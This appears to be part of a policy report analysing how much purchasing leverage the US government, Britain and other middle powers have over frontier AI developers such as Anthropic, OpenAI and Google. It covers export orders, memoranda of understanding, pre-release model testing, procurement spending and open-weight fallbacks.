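A developer may offer a government low prices or easy terms because it wants regulatory favours from that government. Those favours could easily be worth more than the sales. In a hypothetical case, a developer is building ten data centres that will each earn $1 billion a year in profit, so opening one a month late costs about $83 million. If better relations with officials gave each site a 10% chance of opening a month earlier, they would be worth about $83 million in total. By comparison, Anthropic would earn only $55 million on $500 million of public-sector sales at its third-quarter operating margin.

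That is a motive, but it doesn't show that companies received anything. The government did make policies that developers wanted. On 23 July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's one-dollar deal, the president signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. But projects qualified mainly by their size and importance, whether or not their owners sold AI to agencies cheaply. The order also came before the discounts, so it could not have been a reward for them, though companies could have offered them to stay in favour.

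The same problem weakens the link between discounts and federal efforts to limit state AI laws. If a court strikes down a state law, every developer benefits, including those that charge the government full price. A single company therefore has little reason to offer a discount in return. It might still offer one if it thought officials would listen to its advice about which laws to challenge.

Export licences for chips are easier to give to one company and withhold from another. In early 2026 Commerce relaxed its review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and that May Nvidia joined the Pentagon's classified-network agreements. Only the timing suggests a connection. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that Trump promised AMD and Intel the same treatment for similar chips, but neither was among the eight companies in those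 agreements. Relaxing the review is also an unlikely favour to AI developers, because it helps their Chinese competitors.

Favours would be more valuable if export licences were hard to get. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter citing reports that Commerce's export bureau had stopped issuing them on time. If the reports were right, an official who could speed up an application would have had something to offer a friendly company. But the trade publication behind some of these reports blamed dysfunction and low morale, which would delay applications whether or not the company was friendly.

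Developers also want help selling abroad. The administration cut off foreign customers in June even though it had a programme to promote American AI exports. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who concluded that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to the people making decisions.

Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperating with agencies gives a developer little protection. In the spring of 2026 the company worked with the Treasury, Commerce and other agencies as they developed the president's executive order on AI security. The president signed the order on 2 June, and Anthropic received Lutnick's letter ten days later. The June settlement is the clearest example of a developer getting relief in return for something, and the developer offered security work, not cheap software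 or looser military terms.

### Whether a buyer that regulates always has leverage

Commerce's June order strongly supports the view that a government with regulatory powers can make a developer do almost anything. Commerce did not have to prove its legal theory first, and Anthropic could not safely wait for a court to reject it. The threat of a similar order may also have influenced OpenAI, which had received none. Two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request, even though the president's June order had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release and may have shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Spencer Fane concludes that directives like Lutnick's make the voluntary system coercive in practice.

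The opposing view is that law, politics and the government's own interests make such power hard to use for long. A court blocked most of the measures against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute after a month, and the House letter on export controls showed that both parties had doubts. There is also a precedent against nationalisation, which Nolan includes among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to avert a strike, even though the country was at war in Korea.

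The government also harms itself when it disables a leading American model. Companies used the withdrawn models to find flaws in their own code, so the order hindered defenders as well as attackers. CEPA expected Chinese models, which US export controls cannot reach, to match Fable's abilities within months. A long ban would therefore have weakened an American company while doing less and less to keep the technology from other countries. The government's decision to restore Mythos first to organisations that protect critical infrastructure suggests it understood this.

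These limits protect a company much less in the first few days than over several months. A developer can eventually defeat an unlawful order in court, but by then its customers may have left and a share sale may have slipped by a year. This gives the government considerable leverage when it wants something the company can provide quickly and easily. Anthropic, for example, could revoke one customer's access or train a classifier in days or weeks, and neither step conflicted with its principles.

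The company's military restrictions were different because it regarded them as part of its reason for existing. Export controls are also poorly suited to removing them. A court would ask how keeping a model from foreign spies relates to the surveillance of Americans, and an official who linked the two would give the company evidence of an improper motive.

A state can generally stop a company from selling something more easily than it can make the company build something well. Commerce could get Fable withdrawn in an evening because Anthropic only had to switch it off. Training next year's model for uses the company opposes would take months of work from engineers who could resign, and competitors would be eager to hire them.

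## Whether middle powers gain leverage by buying American AI

The US government could get Anthropic's models withdrawn in an evening because Anthropic is an American company. Britain, France and Japan have no such power over the American developers whose models they use. They are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power more narrowly, as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer of its own. It cannot regulate a model while a company is building it, but its market, rules or regional influence may still affect how companies deploy the model there.

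### What Britain agreed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. In February, in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government services, and to continue Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, is vaguer, and much of it lists things the partnership "may include", such as skills workshops and a programme for sharing technical information.

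The most specific of the three is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December. It lasts 36 months. Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and gives British scientists priority access to its research tools. It will also try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

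None of these promises is legally binding, so Britain could not sue if a company broke one. The Google memorandum also creates no financial commitments, and it says that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. DSIT probably had little choice about including that term, because public bodies generally have to treat bidders fairly. But it means Britain ruled out offering contracts in return for access, which a private customer could do.

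These companies did get some government work. Anthropic says DSIT chose it to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* notes that OpenAI's models already powered several of the civil service's "Humphrey" tools, including one that sorts public responses to consultations. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* reports that Google Cloud offered civil servants free training. As with the one-dollar deals in Washington, the companies gained users who may later find it hard to leave. In June 2026, the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology suppliers.

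Australia's economy is about half the size of Britain's, but it obtained similar promises. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with Anthropic, in which the company agreed to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and explore expanding its presence in the country. If these promises depended on how much a government buys, Britain, as the larger customer, should have obtained noticeably better ones.

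### Early access to models, and how Britain nearly lost it

Testing models before release is the most valuable concession Britain has obtained from the developers, and it owes this mainly to expertise. The government set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models. Anthropic's research with the institute began before the first memorandum, which only promised to continue it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute on safety research.

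A developer also benefits from sending its models to AISI. Skilled outsiders look for dangerous flaws for free, and flaws are much easier to fix before release than afterwards. AISI can therefore influence a developer by finding flaws the developer wants to know about. But it cannot make the developer fix them or delay the release, and the developer can stop sending models at any time.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) their new models until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, all released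 on 22 September. An American official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies".

The White House reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about whether any outcome would be permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

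Britain's contracts and memoranda did not prevent the interruption, and there is no sign that Britain threatened to cancel any contract to end it. Diplomacy seems to have worked, perhaps because AISI's tests are also useful to the United States. The two countries had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. The developers also remained willing to work with Britain. Later in October, Koopman (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that all three were supporting a new British laboratory.

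### What Britain spends on AI

The British government does not seem to know, or at least does not say, how much it spends on AI. When a member of Parliament asked in March 2026 for the total value of AI contracts and the share going to foreign companies, the minister replied with links to two contract databases (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

The best available figures on UK public sector AI contracts come from Tussell, a company that analyses public contracts. Its *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 554 contracts worth £1.59 billion in 2026 up to October, already more than in any earlier year. Contracts since 2018 total £5.2 billion, of which American suppliers won £2.28 billion and British suppliers just under £2.2 billion.

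Very little of this money has gone directly to frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not among the ten largest suppliers on Tussell's list, so each has won less than the £111 million that the tenth-largest has won since 2018. They may have earned more through cloud companies and integrators such as Palantir, which has won £670 million.

Tussell finds AI contracts by searching for keywords, so its total includes a lot besides AI models. One supercomputer contract with the Met Office, the national weather service, accounts for £1 billion. The fourth-largest supplier is Hochtief, a construction company. Its £300 million exactly matches Blackpool Council's total, so both figures probably come from one contract. *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026), also from Tussell, puts the 2025 total at £699 million, while the tracker gives £1.18 billion.

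### What several countries could achieve by buying together

If Britain kept awarding contracts at the same rate, its total for 2026 would be about £2 billion, or $2.7 billion at $1.33 to the pound. Suppose France, Germany, Japan and Canada each spent as much, and all five countries bought their models from Anthropic. The table compares their combined spending with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

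| What the figure includes | Britain, per year | Five countries, per year | Five countries' share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public AI contracts | $2.7 billion | $13.5 billion | 20% |
| Models only, if they take a tenth of the total | $270 million | $1.35 billion | 2% |
| A developer just outside Tussell's top ten | $73 million | $365 million | 0.5% |

Most of the money in the first row pays for supercomputers, consultants and buildings, so the five governments could not threaten to withhold it from Anthropic, though an advocate of joint buying might quote the figure. The second row is a guess. The third assumes that a developer won £110 million of British contracts, all in the past two years, which is the most that Tussell's list allows for direct sales over that period.

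Even in the second row, the five countries would account for 2% of one developer's revenue. If they split their orders among three developers to avoid depending on one, each developer would get $450 million, which is 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin of 11%, $450 million in revenue would yield about $50 million in profit. The five governments could put that profit at risk only if they agreed on a demand and were all willing to stop buying.

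A pool of this size could probably get a good price, though. US federal agencies, buying together through the GSA, got half-price tokens from OpenAI without promising to spend anything. A group of middle powers could reasonably expect a similar discount and common terms on data protection and notice of changes. Developers already offer such terms to large customers, so they would give up little by agreeing.

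Keeping the group together would be harder if it asked for something developers disliked. A company could offer one member a research office or earlier access to models in return for a separate deal. France would also want the group to consider the French developer Mistral, while a country with no AI industry would just want the best model.

### How the supplier's home government can cut access

Unlike the Pentagon, a foreign buyer risks having the supplier's own government stop the sale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the export order. Buying through a large cloud platform did not help, because the order applied to Anthropic and every platform lost the models at once. *Anthropic asks the full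 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Indian developers lost them overnight.

The practical harm was limited because the older models still worked, but the order at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. By July, the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A foreign ministry that wants such a model may have to satisfy the US government as well as the developer.

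A dispute over email had raised the same concern a year earlier. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The accounts therefore differ on who was responsible for the disconnection and whether it counts as cutting off the court.

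On either account, Khan lost the use of Microsoft's services because of a decision in Washington. The court's value as a customer could not have changed that, because an American company that knowingly breaks sanctions can face criminal charges. The case is an imperfect guide to how an allied government might be treated, since the sanctions targeted one person and Microsoft kept serving the court. Still, the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

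These episodes suggest that buying more American AI could leave a middle power with less leverage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. If Britain runs its tax office and hospitals on American models, the American developer gains a little revenue, but Britain will have a serious problem if the models become unavailable.

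### France, Canada, the Gulf states and the EU

France and Canada each have a domestic AI developer. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. In August 2025 Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto company to which it had earlier promised up to C$240 million for computing. Neither company is at the frontier in the ranking that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, where the top 50 models all come from the United States or China.

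Access to a second-best model helps a government avoid bad terms more than it helps the government impose its own. Suppose an American model is worth 100 to a French ministry and Mistral's is worth 80. The ministry loses 20 by refusing the American company's terms, compared with 100 if it had no alternative, so it can reject many more of them. But the American company loses the same small account whether or not the ministry has an alternative.

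France has far more purchasing leverage over Mistral than over Anthropic. A $100 million contract would be a quarter of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $400 million a year, but only 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A government that wants a model built to its own requirements may do better as a major customer of a smaller company, if it can accept a weaker model.

The Gulf states can offer AI developers capital and power for data centres as well as orders for software. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, and has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, HUMAIN, plans to spend more than $100 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so five gigawatts would cost about $200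 billion, a large sum even compared with Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. A developer short of power or capital therefore has a good reason to keep such a partner happy.

So far, though, the United States has extracted more visible concessions from the Emirates than the Emirates have from developers. The terms of the partnership included American export conditions and limits on working with China. A Gulf state has the most leverage before it builds a data center, when it can still take its money elsewhere. Afterwards it owns an expensive site that is of little use for frontier AI without American chips.

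The EU's regulations and market give it much more leverage than its purchases do. Under its AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than the $1.35 billion a year that five governments together might spend on models. The EU can impose these fines only for breaches of specific duties, such as those on safety and documentation. It could not use the act to settle a military dispute like the Pentagon's because, as Constantin notes, the act excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

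The EU is also building computing capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe plans for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. In November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven, according to Xinhua. Seven of that size would hold about 700,000 processors, not many more than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count at a single xAI site.

### Guarantees, local hosting and open-weight fallbacks

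Middle powers can seek a promise of continued access from the developer or from the US government. A developer's promise cannot override American law. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but a court case takes at least weeks, which is far too long to stop an order like the one in June. Contracts can still provide for refunds and help with switching, which would reduce the damage.

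A promise from Washington would address the right risk, which is that the US government restricts access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They also explain why such promises may not be enough. The possibility of losing GPS in a crisis was enough for Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. The United States has given its own forces firmer protection, through an order that a foreign customer could not give an American company. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling or degrading any model the armed forces depend on unless the government approves.

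Local hosting helps only if the buyer holds its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and even that copy would receive no updates if the developer withdrew. An American company could still switch off a model it rented out from a data centre near London. The June order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so a British agency might have needed an American licence to share its copy with another agency. About 70% of the national AI projects in an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski involve a foreign partner, usually American.

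Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already holds. The most capable one Woodward and Rogoyski discuss is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested it against leading closed models, with the closed models' safeguards switched off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
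| Software flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 would thus be a poor replacement for a model like Mythos for finding security flaws, but it may be adequate for summarising documents. It is also demanding to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building the capacity to run such models for its most important services would cost a state between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and a download site can close as suddenly as a commercial service.

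Britain has begun to buy this kind of protection. On 2 December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts from a £180 million programme for British AI companies. Neither of the two companies is trying to build a frontier model. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one company's model for another's, and Doubleword will receive £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on computers in Britain.

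### How much leverage middle powers have

The case that middle powers have leverage is strong if it includes everything they control. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so losing foreign markets would hurt them. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, that share would be worth more than $13 billion a year, about ten times what the five governments in the example might spend on models. Middle powers also control supplies that developers need. The Dutch company ASML leads the market for the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. A coalition that tied public contracts, market access and supplies to the same demand could put far more at risk than the Pentagon did by cancelling its purchases.

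Such a coalition would be hard to form and would harm its members. Their banks and hospitals would lose the best models while criminals kept using whatever they could get. The Gulf states want American chips, Britain wants early access for its testers, and France wants customers for Mistral, so the US government or a developer could offer each of them something to stay out. If the US government objected to the coalition's demand, a developer would have to weigh its foreign sales against criminal charges at home, as Anthropic did in June.

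The case against leverage is more convincing when a government relies on purchases alone. Britain's agreements contain no example of a developer changing its usage policy, or the behaviour of its main model, to win British business. The closest is Google's plan for a version of Gemini that follows the English curriculum, which it would presumably like to sell to schools anyway. Middle powers can use their spending to get lower prices, local features and better data terms, but they need regulation, expertise or diplomacy to get anything a developer or the US government would rather not give them.

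Middle powers could make a threat to leave a supplier more believable by first running their services on another model for a week. The two British contracts that would help with this total £5.1 million, or 0.3% of the value of AI contracts awarded by Britain's public sector in roughly the first ten months of 2026.
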